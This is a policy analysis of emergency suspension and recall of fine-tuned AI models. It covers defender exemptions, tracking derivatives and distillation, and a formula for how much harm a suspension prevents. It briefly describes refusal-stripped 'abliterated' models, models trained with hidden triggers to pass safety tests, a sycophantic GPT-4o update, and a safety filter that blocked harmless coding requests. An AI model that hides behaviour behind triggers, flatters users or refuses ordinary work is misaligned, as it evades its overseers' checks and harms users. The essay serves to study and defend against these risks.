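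In the survey accompanying Pan's study, 69 percent of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. A team handling medical records relied on its contract with the model provider to keep the records out of training. Two of the interviewed teams had spent months collecting and labelling data to build a test set because their fields had no public data. They could reuse the test set on a new model, but experts would have to check many of the answers again.

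However, some regulated teams in the study had chosen open models because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data with a provider. A Foundry customer that has to leave GPT-4.1 can also switch to one of Foundry's open-weight models without changing supplier. It would still have to repeat its tests, but it might avoid months of negotiation. When AliciaFrame announced these models in December 2025, Microsoft offered them as a public preview, and a hospital or bank may not accept a preview for important work.

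The objection therefore grows stronger the longer the suspension lasts. In a suspension of a few days, honest customers keep their working models and the attacker has to change his plans. By the third month, he has long since moved to an open model, while the slowest honest customers are still waiting for legal review. This is a good argument for an expiry date, though whether the suspension is worthwhile also depends on how much harm it prevents in its first days.

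### Sparing defenders from the suspension

A provider could reduce these losses by exempting some customers, most simply with a list of approved users. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that limits how often customers may use a model but exempts safety-critical customers approved beforehand, such as emergency services and energy companies. The developer then contacts the safety-critical customers it had missed to discuss fallback systems. The scheme depends on drawing up the list in advance, because a company that does so during the emergency will leave people out.

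The provider could delay jobs instead of refusing them. A two-day wait would be a minor inconvenience for most businesses, and those using Microsoft's discounted training have already agreed to wait. The delay would also do little to hinder an attacker unless someone examines the job in the meantime.

That means manual review, which looks affordable at this scale. If 500 customers each submitted two jobs a week and each job took half an hour to review, the provider would need about 13 full-time reviewers. It would be harder to give those reviewers the information they need. They could spot a list of harmful requests by reading the training file, but harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so they would have to test the finished model too. Some files also contain medical or financial records that the customer's contract may not allow reviewers to read.

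Reviewers would find safety researchers especially hard to vet, because a study of how training removes refusals needs the same harmful examples that an attacker would upload. A reviewer could not tell a researcher from an attacker by the file alone, and would need to know who had uploaded it and what that person had agreed to do with the result.

### The early return of Mythos 5

The US government tried an exemption for defenders in June 2026, though it applied to a finished model rather than a fine-tuning service. Anthropic had been offering Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the programme included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. They lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. IBTimes UK's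 *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that 200 firms kept access to an unrestricted model, apparently the earlier version of Mythos that Anthropic had shared since April. If so, the defenders lost less than it first appeared.

Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Releasing the model with weaker safeguards first makes sense if officials were judging the users rather than the model, because Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were. Lutnick also let approved organisations share the model with their foreign employees, according to Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic therefore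 no longer had to check each person's nationality.

The exemption was slow to help defenders and helped only some of them. It came after two weeks, and Anthropic then had to set up access for each approved organisation. The public got Fable back on 1 July, only five days after Lutnick's letter. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, cited an unnamed source who put the number of approved companies and institutions at more than 100. All were American. If all of them were already Glasswing members, up to half of the programme's members were still shut out. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the rest, including its international partners.

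Defenders outside the programme got a weaker tool when Fable returned. Anthropic had trained a filter to satisfy the government, and it flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and sent them to an older model.

### Who counts as a defender

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about this before the exemption existed. Mint, citing WIRED, reported that the June order followed the discovery that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that US officials believed had ties to China. If that report is right, the dispute over one company on an approved list helped cause everyone else on the list to lose access. Other accounts of the order put more weight on Amazon's finding that Fable's safeguards could fail.

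The content of a request does not show whether it is meant for defense or attack either. In its response to the order, reported in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic argued that security teams use the capability in question every day to protect systems. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so an official who wants to allow repair and refuse exploitation has to decide based on who is asking.

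Critics objected to how officials made that decision. OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 approved customers, which it did not name. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the approach as "No law. No process. No oversight" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said nobody knew how the companies were chosen or why others were left out. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he disliked the government "picking the customers".

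Letting companies choose who gets access also has drawbacks. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described selective access as a new source of power in the security industry, because AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm without access may lose business to a large one that has it, however good its staff are. Large organisations are also easier to approve than volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, who may do as much for security as a Fortune 500 company but have no compliance department to vouch for them. Anthropic acknowledged part of this gap in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a wider verification programme for defenders and a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities.

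Meanwhile, attackers could use open-weight models without anyone's approval. The security blog rud.is (2026) complained in August that Mythos 5 was still available only by invitation, while GLM-5.3, which the blog's author considered equally capable, was free to all. Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills, which suggests he overstated its capability. But an excluded defender who falls back on GLM-5.3 has, at best, the same tool as the attacker.

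Part of the list already exists for fine-tuning, since Microsoft approves each GPT-5 customer and OpenAI serves only established accounts. Neither company chose those customers for their value to defence. Anthropic described the organisations approved under the June criteria as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Most university laboratories do neither, so those criteria would exclude them. A list restricted to American organisations would also exclude the UK's AI Security Institute. To protect safety research, the list would need a separate category that requires a named project, a limit on who may use the resulting model, and a date for deleting the model. Officials and providers would have to agree on those terms before an emergency, since in June they needed two weeks to readmit organisations that Anthropic had already vetted.

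## Whether fine-tuned models already deployed can be recalled

A suspension stops customers from making new fine-tuned models, but only a recall stops them from using the ones they already have. If a service holds 10,000 fine-tuned models and customers add 100 a day, a 30-day suspension would prevent 3,000 new ones and leave the existing 10,000 running, including any that are dangerous.

A customer whose model is recalled can recreate it, because they still have the training file. If fine-tuning stays open, they can upload the file again and have a near-copy within hours. They could also take it to another provider, and Microsoft invited customers to do so with their existing OpenAI code. To keep a dangerous derivative out of use, the provider and any other company that offers the same base model also have to refuse that customer's new fine-tuning jobs.

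### Derivatives on the developer's own servers

OpenAI has the most control over fine-tuned models that run on its own machines, because it holds both the base model and the adapter that modifies it. Someone who stole only the adapter couldn't use it without the base model.

OpenAI can refuse to load a single adapter, or every adapter for a given base model, while the base model stays available. Past outages suggest that a whole family of fine-tuned models can fail at once. In the forum thread *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a customer reported that every request to their fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models began to fail at about 20:50 UTC on 19 February, though the models had worked that morning. The base models were unaffected. OpenAI reported another outage that affected only fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini.

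*All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today* describes a third case, in which all of one customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models stopped working on the same day. The customer could still list the training jobs, so those records had survived. New models fine-tuned that day also failed immediately. A deliberate block of this kind would therefore also achieve most of what a suspension would, since an attacker gains nothing from training a model they cannot run. However, all three cases were faults, and they don't show how long OpenAI would need for a planned recall.

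A provider could also recall a derivative but keep the customer's application running, by ignoring the adapter (BA) and answering with the base weights (W) alone. A school's chatbot, for example, would lose its trained style and skills but regain the base model's safety training. Google does something similar with ordinary models. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), from 1 December 2026 Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, which changes the answers, speed and cost. Requests to a retired OpenAI model fail. For the chatbot, falling back to the base model seems better than an error. For software that needs answers in a fixed format, the fallback could be worse, because the operator would notice an error at once but might miss subtly wrong answers.

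### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI has already removed whole families of fine-tuned models in a routine retirement. In April 2026 it announced a group of shutdowns for 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts 17 entries in the group, six of them for fine-tuned models, including those based on GPT-4 and o4-mini. Each of the six covered every model that customers had fine-tuned from its base.

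The shutdown went ahead for the base models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later that OpenAI had withdrawn older versions of GPT-4 and o1. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports the same for o3-mini and o4-mini. By 18 November, OpenAI had dropped the October models from its list of upcoming retirements. Neither news report mentions whether the fine-tuned versions stopped too. They very probably did, but that is an inference from OpenAI's published schedule and its rule that derivatives retire with their base models.

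Customers had six months to prepare for the October shutdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast an emergency recall would be. It does show that OpenAI is willing to shut down every customer's fine-tuned versions of a model at once, without examining any of them. OpenAI recommended untuned models as replacements, such as GPT-5.4 nano for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano.

When OpenAI retired fine-tuned models in the past, customers could fine-tune replacements on its newer base models. In 2023, OpenAI told developers in *gpt 4 api general availability* that they would have to do this to continue using fine-tuned models after 4 January 2024. Customers whose fine-tuned models disappear on 14 January 2027 will not have that option at OpenAI, which stops accepting fine-tuning jobs eight days earlier.

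OpenAI's notices also show how easily customers could misread a recall. Digital Matters found two entries from 2023 on the same page stating that derivatives of retired base models "are not affected". They applied only to retirements announced that year, but a customer searching the page for "fine-tuned" would have found them. OpenAI also promised to keep derivatives running until their base models were "deprecated". OpenAI defines a model as deprecated once its retirement is announced, so a literal reader would have expected the derivatives to stop in April. An emergency order should avoid the word "deprecated" and state the hour at which requests to the derivatives must fail.

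### Derivatives at a cloud partner

If Microsoft followed the schedule it published in June, customers who fine-tuned o4-mini through Microsoft could still use their fine-tuned models after OpenAI's October shutdown. The table compares when each company planned to stop running fine-tuned models, using the OpenAI dates in force in November 2026.

| Derivatives of | End at OpenAI | End at Microsoft | Extra time at Microsoft |
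|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 | 358 days |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 | 356 days |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 | 273 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 260 days |

In June, Microsoft gave no end date for derivatives of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model its customers could train. It had also already moved some dates, having earlier scheduled derivatives of GPT-4o to end on 31 March 2027, six months before the date in the table.

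The extra time is convenient for customers in a routine retirement, but in an emergency it could leave a fine-tuned model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to run with a counterpart on Foundry, trained on the same file and still answering requests. OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to disable it. Microsoft normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to retire one on shorter notice in an emergency if it has security or compliance problems. Other developers face the same division of control, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

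#### Copies in other regions

Microsoft also lets customers copy a fine-tuned model, which makes it harder to find all the versions. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) describes a feature that copies a checkpoint to another region or subscription within the same tenant (the customer's overall account with Microsoft). The customer can deploy the copy and train it further, and deleting the original does not affect it.

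Suppose a company fine-tunes a model in Sweden, copies it to a subscription in the United States, and fine-tunes the copy on new data to make a third model. An order that names only the Swedish model would leave the other two running, and they might have different names or give different answers. A European order might also not reach the American copies, because the Commission's powers cover the European market and those copies might serve only American users.

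Microsoft still controls these models, because they all run on its machines, belong to one tenant and depend on the same base weights. It could search the tenant for copies or, if there were no time, block every derivative of that base in all regions. The recall order would need to cover "this model, its copies and anything trained from them", and Microsoft would need records good enough to carry it out.

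#### Private and disconnected installations

Providers could still switch off fine-tuned models under some private arrangements, because they operate the machines. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown. Microsoft also sells reserved capacity, and it runs separate clouds for government customers with their own selection of models. A recall could miss these customers if staff applied it only to the standard service.

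If a developer placed its weights on a customer's own equipment with no network connection, for example in a military facility, it could not disable a derivative remotely. It would have to telephone the customer and rely on the contract, or send someone. The developer could prepare by making the software require a new licence key every week, so that a derivative would stop working within seven days if the developer withheld the key. This would be a hazard for a customer who needs the system most when communications have failed, because a new key might not arrive.

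Casper and colleagues discuss a related technique, hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure hardware. It could stop a customer from moving the weights to another machine, but ending use of the weights on the approved machine would still require a key that expires or a person with access. Casper and colleagues regard the specialised equipment as a significant barrier to practical use, so a developer could not add this protection during an emergency.

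### Downloaded weights

No developer can recall weights that someone has downloaded, whether from a public site or from a service such as Crusoe's.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because people already had their own copies.

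#### What a repository takedown achieves

Most people get open-weight models from a repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models for others to download. Removing a derivative from the site can make it much less accessible to newcomers, especially those who wouldn't know where else to look. Removal works best if it happens early. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. Many of those downloads were probably repeats by the same organisations, but a takedown after a week would still have been too late to contain the model.

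Removing the base model would do even less to stop an existing derivative. The adapter needs the base, as it does at OpenAI, but here the user has copies of both. Adapters are also easy to share. If an adapter is less than one percent of the size of its base, an adapter for a 16 GB model is under 160 MB, small enough to send through almost any file-transfer service.

A site could block exact copies of a file it has removed by comparing digital fingerprints. Changing a single number in the weights gives the file a new fingerprint, so the block would stop only careless uploaders. Derivatives are even harder to block, because someone may fine-tune the forbidden model again or merge its weights with another model's. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed several times in different countries, and that repositories can struggle to identify and remove models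 that break their rules, even on their own sites.

Companies that host open-weight models for other people are a better point of control. Running a trillion-weight derivative can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month in rented GPUs, so many users reach such models through a host. If the major hosts refused to run a dangerous derivative, those users would lose access just as they would if a closed model were withdrawn, but people running small models on their own computers would be unaffected.

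#### How many derivatives are public

The number of public derivatives makes case-by-case takedowns difficult. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined text models on Hugging Face with 1 to 2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and found about 2,700 derivatives tagged to just four base models. The count excludes larger models and any derivative whose uploader did not name the base.

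A keyword filter left about 1,300 derivatives. Han and Takahashi had a language model check each one's description for the task, training method, dataset and any safety information. They then chose mostly well-documented models for testing, so their sample probably makes the records look better than they are. Even so, some of the chosen models had no safety note in their descriptions.

One study tested nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B family on harmful requests, using Meta's safety-trained version as the reference. The other eight scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, but one of them was the raw model from before safety training, which scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the seven actual derivatives scored an average of 3.1 points lower, and most of that loss comes from a single model that scored 14.2 points lower. Another derivative scored 6.2 points higher than the reference.

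The models' names didn't reliably indicate which ones were unsafe. "Abliterated" is a common label for a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. The derivative with that label lost only 1.9 points, while one tuned for programming lost 3.1. A repository that searched for suspicious names would have removed the abliterated model and kept the programming one. Seven small models are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to base takedown lists on descriptions.

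#### Offering a repair

Han and Takahashi propose a repair that the owner of a derivative can apply without further training. They compare the base model's internal activity on contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the average difference as a "safety direction". They turn this direction into a small correction S and add it to each derivative of the same base:

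W″ = W + BA + S.

On the Llama models, the correction raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them, with little change in general ability. Safety also improved on the Qwen models, but with more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability.

For open-weight models, the correction takes effect only if the model's owner applies it. A business that wants a safe chatbot may well do so, but an attacker won't. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the correction withstands someone who deliberately works around it. A closed provider could add such a correction to every derivative of a base model, and customers could not remove it. The provider would first have to test the method on its own models, because the largest models in the study had 27 billion weights.

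### Models trained on a derivative's answers

Distillation can preserve a fine-tuned model's behaviour even if the provider deletes every copy of the model. A model trained on its answers has its own weights, so it keeps working after the original is deleted. The user also still has the saved answers and can train on them again.

Training an open model on a fine-tuned model's answers costs little on a small scale. TecAdmin puts OpenAI's price for GPT-5 output at $10 per million tokens, so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. Training an open model with 8 billion weights on those answers three times would take about 80 minutes on one GPU, by the estimate C ≈ 6ND, and cost about $4 in rent. The small model would not acquire all the abilities of a much larger one. It could more easily pick up a willingness to answer harmful requests, and it can pick up misalignment in the same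 way.

龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* quotes an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic warned that a distilled model could inherit dangerous capabilities and reach users without adequate safeguards, even if the original had strict protections. The article also cites a former Anthropic researcher, who told The Information that preventing distillation completely is "basically impossible". Supporters of open-source software answered that open models, including those distilled from Anthropic's, help developers defend themselves against cyberattacks. Their argument is about whether distillation does more good than harm, and it gives no reason to think a recall could undo it.

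A recall can still limit distillation by cutting off the supply of answers. Someone who has collected 500 answers when the derivative is withdrawn will have a worse imitation than someone who has collected 50,000. Investigators could start by checking the provider's logs for accounts that requested unusually many answers, but they would have more trouble recognising the finished model. Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but a model distilled onto a different base would probably look unrelated to the original.

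### Finding the dangerous derivatives

A provider has to identify a dangerous derivative before it can disable it. If the provider has confirmed one case, good records make finding others much easier. It can look for other jobs from the same account, jobs that used the same or a similar training file, and later jobs that started from the same checkpoint. For this it needs an inventory that links every derivative to its base model, training data, copies and the applications that use it.

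The provider can record most of this automatically, since the work happens on its machines. It is less likely to know which applications depend on a derivative. Batista advises customers facing a shutdown to search their code and configuration files for the names of affected models, and to check outside services, where the name may be in a settings menu. During a recall, each customer would have to do the same search in a hurry.

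For open-weight models, researchers have to work out which models were derived from which by examining the models themselves. Casper and colleagues describe methods that do this from the weights alone, and statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also place a watermark in a model, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern across its weights. A watermark that depends on the text-generation software is weaker because users can switch it off. Surveys have found that it is still hard to make a watermark that is difficult both to detect and to remove. These methods help to establish where a model came from, but they don't show whether it is dangerous.

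#### Retesting every derivative

A provider with no confirmed case to start from can test all its derivatives. Computing costs would not be the main obstacle. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts across 15 public tests. Running all of them on 10,000 hosted derivatives would take about 125 million requests. At 1,000 tokens per request and $0.50 per million tokens (TecAdmin's December price for output from OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna), this would cost about $63,000. Larger models would cost more, and a shorter test could cut the cost by 90%.

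The greater difficulty is that dangerous derivatives are probably rare. Let p be the share of derivatives that are dangerous, d the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of harmless derivatives that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged models that are really dangerous is then

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 derivatives are dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 209 models, of which 9, or about 4 percent, would be dangerous. If each model took half an hour to review, 13 reviewers could check them all in about one working day. The provider could disable all 209 in the meantime and leave the other 98 percent of its customers' models running.

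One of the ten dangerous derivatives would still pass the test, and it might well be the worst, because a capable attacker can train a model to behave normally except in response to a particular phrase. A misaligned model can also pass standard tests without such training, as the repaired versions of GPT-4o did. A test that detects 90 percent of the dangerous models made by careless customers could therefore detect a much smaller share of those made by a skilled attacker.

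Testing models is harder for public repositories. Casper and colleagues point to the number of models, their varied designs and the constant arrival of new ones. Repository operators would also want to know how each model behaves after further fine-tuning, since any user can retrain it. Each test would then require a training job, which multiplies the cost.

#### Disabling all of them

If a provider disables every derivative of a base model, it doesn't need to find the dangerous ones, at least on its own servers. But this also breaks applications that people may rely on, and in the example above it would take 10,000 models out of use to stop 10. The provider could justify that for a few hours if it had strong evidence of a serious attack and no way to identify the source. Each further day is harder to justify, because the provider could be testing models and restoring those that pass.

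A provider could first restore fine-tuned models that have run for months without complaint and whose owners it can reach by phone, and leave those trained shortly before the emergency until last. Customers who can accept the base model's answers could switch to it immediately. An attacker might own an old fine-tuned model with a clean record, so the provider should use age only to set the order of testing.

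Monitoring use may be more effective than either testing every derivative or disabling them all. A stored derivative harms nobody until someone runs it, and anyone using it for an attack that needs thousands of answers has to send the requests through the provider's servers, which gives the provider many chances to notice. The provider can check the answers for signs of an attack and cut off the derivative that produced them. This would come too late to prevent a harm that needs only one answer, such as one supplying a missing step in making a weapon.

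## Calculating the marginal effect in different emergencies

A suspension can prevent at most the harm people would have done through the fine-tuning service. It will usually prevent less, because some of them will do the same harm with another model. Subtracting that harm gives the suspension's marginal effect.

Researchers developed this kind of comparison to judge open-weight models. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argued that the critical question was how much risk these models add to that from closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out six steps for answering it. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk without open models, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk,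 asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. The paper found that only one of seven published studies of misuse covered all six steps.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in early 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for it. It found a considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier to produce and users could easily get round any safeguards.

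Judging a suspension requires reversing the comparison and asking how much harm the closed service adds when anyone can download open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines of this kind. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, citing work by Qi's team on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and accepts lighter ones for models well below it. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which has an interest in the subject because it makes the GLM models. If the same reasoning were applied in reverse, fine-tuning would be suspended first for closed models that are ahead of open ones and last for GPT-4.1.

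### A formula for new projects

Call each attempt to train a model for a harmful purpose a project, and suppose that all projects would do equal harm. If the service stays open, the projects planned for the coming weeks would do a total harm H. During a suspension, a share s of them switch to a substitute, where each does q times its original harm. The harm that still happens is s × q × H, so the suspension prevents the fraction

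(H − sqH) / H = 1 − sq.

The rest still happens, though perhaps a few days later. The values in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Share that switch (s) | Relative harm after switching (q) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −8% |

In the first row, nearly everyone switches to a substitute that works just as well, so the suspension achieves little. If the substitute is weaker, the suspension's marginal effect rises to 46 percent, even though just as many people switch. The suspension also works well when most people can't switch.

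In the last row, the suspension makes matters worse, which happens whenever q is greater than 1/s (about 1.11 if nine in ten switch). This could easily happen with GPT-4.1, since the best open models are more capable and nobody monitors a downloaded copy. Gomes, discussing restrictions on open models, suggests that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of the activity where someone can audit it.

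The formula overstates how much harm a suspension prevents, because it counts every project that doesn't switch as prevented, and some people will wait for the service to reopen. In the third row, 80 percent of projects don't switch. If half of those wait and then go ahead, the suspension postpones 40 percent of the harm and permanently prevents only 48 percent.

### What happened when police closed other services

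Nobody has measured s or q for a fine-tuning service. The closest measured case is probably the market for DDoS attacks, where customers pay a website a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic and knock it offline. Like hosted fine-tuning, these websites let people do something they couldn't set up themselves.

In December 2022, police seized the domains of the 48 largest of these sites, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. Police seized 13 more domains the following May, with minimal effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary fall in attack traffic after the FBI took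 down 15 such sites in 2018.

These figures suggest that s changes over time. Many customers didn't follow their old site to its new address, but within weeks attackers had found enough other ways to bring the total back up. A fine-tuning suspension could lose its effect sooner, because substitutes for the suspended services already exist.

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. Crime usually did not move elsewhere, and when some of it did, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators in that review found displacement in 26 percent of the 572 checks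 they made for it, and in 27 percent they found that crime also fell beyond the targeted area or offence.

The centre's averages come mostly from crimes tied to a place, so its explanation of displacement matters more here. Opportunists tend to give up when an easy chance disappears. Career criminals look for another, especially one similar to what they already know, though they still lose time learning it. Fine-tuning an open model is very similar to fine-tuning a closed one. The centre also warns that some displacement goes unseen because offenders move to places that supply no data, and a private server running a downloaded model would supply none.

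### Adding existing models and honest users

The formula so far covers only new projects. Let N be the harm that new derivatives would do during the suspension, E the harm that existing ones would do, and r the share of E that comes from derivatives the provider recalls. If the owners of recalled models switch as readily as everyone else, the harm prevented is

(N + rE)(1 − sq).

The service in the earlier example has 10,000 fine-tuned models and gains 100 a day. If harm is proportional to the number of days a model is in use, the existing models would account for 300,000 model-days over 30 days. The 3,000 new ones would run for an average of 15 days each, adding 45,000 model-days, or 13 percent of the total. With s at 0.9 and q at 0.6, a suspension without a recall would prevent 46 percent of that 13 percent, or 6 percent of all the harm. Recalling half of the existing models as well would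 raise the figure to 26 percent, and recalling all of them would raise it to 46 percent. A suspension would have to last 200 days before the new models it blocked accounted for half of the harm at stake.

Newly fine-tuned models would matter more if the emergency began with a recent discovery, such as a published method for training a model to stop refusing requests, because few people would have used it yet.

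The losses to honest users then have to come off the total. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, supply one in the form of two ratios to multiply together. Their Value Ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. Their Targetedness Ratio, as their equation has it, is

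(% true positives / % false positives) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses).

The first ratio measures how well a restriction picks out misuses, and the second measures how much it impedes them compared with other uses. Their product is the harm prevented per unit of benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers would train models in a given month. Ten are malicious and would each do $1 million of harm, while the other 990 would each gain $20,000. The Value Ratio is $10 million divided by $19.8 million, or about 0.5. A suspension stops everybody, so the true and false positive rates are both 100 percent and cancel out. Honest customers keep the models they have and lose perhaps 10 percent of their gain through delay. If the suspension prevents 46 percent of the harm, the Targetedness Ratio is 4.6 and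 the product is 2.3, because the suspension prevents $4.6 million of harm and loses about $2 million of benefit. If every project that switches still does its full harm, the suspension prevents only $1 million of harm for the same loss, and the product falls to 0.5.

Whether the suspension is worthwhile in this example depends on q, which is about the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It also changes with each new model, and each strong open release raises it, so an estimate of what a suspension would achieve goes out of date within months. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases in risk from successive open releases can compound, and they want developers to review the total periodically.

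### The value of delay

A few days can be worth a great deal if the danger will soon pass anyway, for instance because a software company is about to fix the flaw that attackers are exploiting. Suppose the danger lasts T days, harm is spread evenly over them, and people who switch lose d days in doing so. The suspension then prevents

1 − sq(1 − d/T).

With s at 0.9, q at 1 and two days lost to switching, a suspension prevents 28 percent of the harm if the flaw will be fixed in ten days, compared with 10 percent if switching were instant. If the danger lasts 100 days, the suspension prevents only 12 percent. Delay is therefore the main argument for suspending a service when nearly all its users can switch, but only if someone uses the time to work on the fix, since otherwise the suspension just postpones the harm.

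### Adaptation and warnings

Attackers also respond to the suspension itself. People who expect one can train a model early and store it, which moves harm from N to E, which only a recall can prevent. Others may learn from the announcement that fine-tuning is useful for the attack. As Tse and colleagues describe, a professional team can also strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for anyone to run. One such release during a suspension could raise s for thousands of unskilled people.

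A warning can also deter people. Before seizing the DDoS sites, British police set up fake ones that told people who registered that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues found in online discussions that the whole campaign had made users feel less safe and had led some operators to leave the market. An earlier campaign of search advertisements, which cost a few thousand pounds, had kept attacks on British targets flat for about six months while attacks elsewhere rose. If a fine-tuning provider told the customers it refused that it had kept their files, it might deter some of the less determined ones.

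By moving people off the service, a suspension would also cut off some evidence of abuse just when investigators most wanted it. Developers of open models can't see how people use them, so Tse and colleagues suggest that they watch for abuse on comparable closed services as a clue to how their own models might be abused.

### Five emergencies

The next table applies the basic formula to five kinds of emergency. The values are guesses chosen to fit the evidence on substitutes, and they cover only harm from new training jobs.

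| Emergency | s | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled misuse, first days | 0.2 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Unskilled misuse, a month later | 0.7 | 0.6 | 58% |
| Skilled, funded group | 0.95 | 1 | 5% |
| Fault in one provider's fine-tuning process | 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% |
| AI agent altering a company's assistant | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| Untrustworthy base model | 1 | 1 | 0% |

#### Unskilled misuse

Suppose someone publishes a training file that makes a closed model help with fraud, with instructions anybody can follow. Refusing new fine-tuning jobs would work well at first, because most people using the file wouldn't know how to train an open model. They resemble the opportunists in the crime research, and some would lose interest.

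The effect would probably last days or weeks. Thousands of open models with disabled safeguards are already public, and once somebody posts simple instructions for running one, s rises. A small model on a home computer is weaker than a hosted GPT-4.1, so q is below 1 in the table, but a larger model run through a careless host might not be weaker.

Disabling existing fine-tuned models also helps, and a provider that has the published file can find the jobs that used it. Withdrawing the base model would hurt far more people for little extra benefit. The category is also smaller than it was, because unskilled newcomers can no longer open fine-tuning accounts at OpenAI.

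#### A skilled, funded group

A group with engineers and money can rent GPUs and train an open model about as strong as GPT-5. A suspension would delay it by a few days, or perhaps longer if it was midway through many rounds of reward training and has to rebuild its setup.

Disabling the group's own derivatives is more useful, because it takes away a working tool at once and may interrupt an attack in progress. The provider can do this only if it knows which accounts belong to the group, and then it can close those accounts without suspending anyone else. The benefit lasts only until the group has a replacement. Withdrawing the base model adds almost nothing.

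The calculation changes if the group has gained access to a private arrangement for tuning a frontier model that no open model can adequately replace. Then q might be well below 1, and ending that arrangement would do more than suspending the public service.

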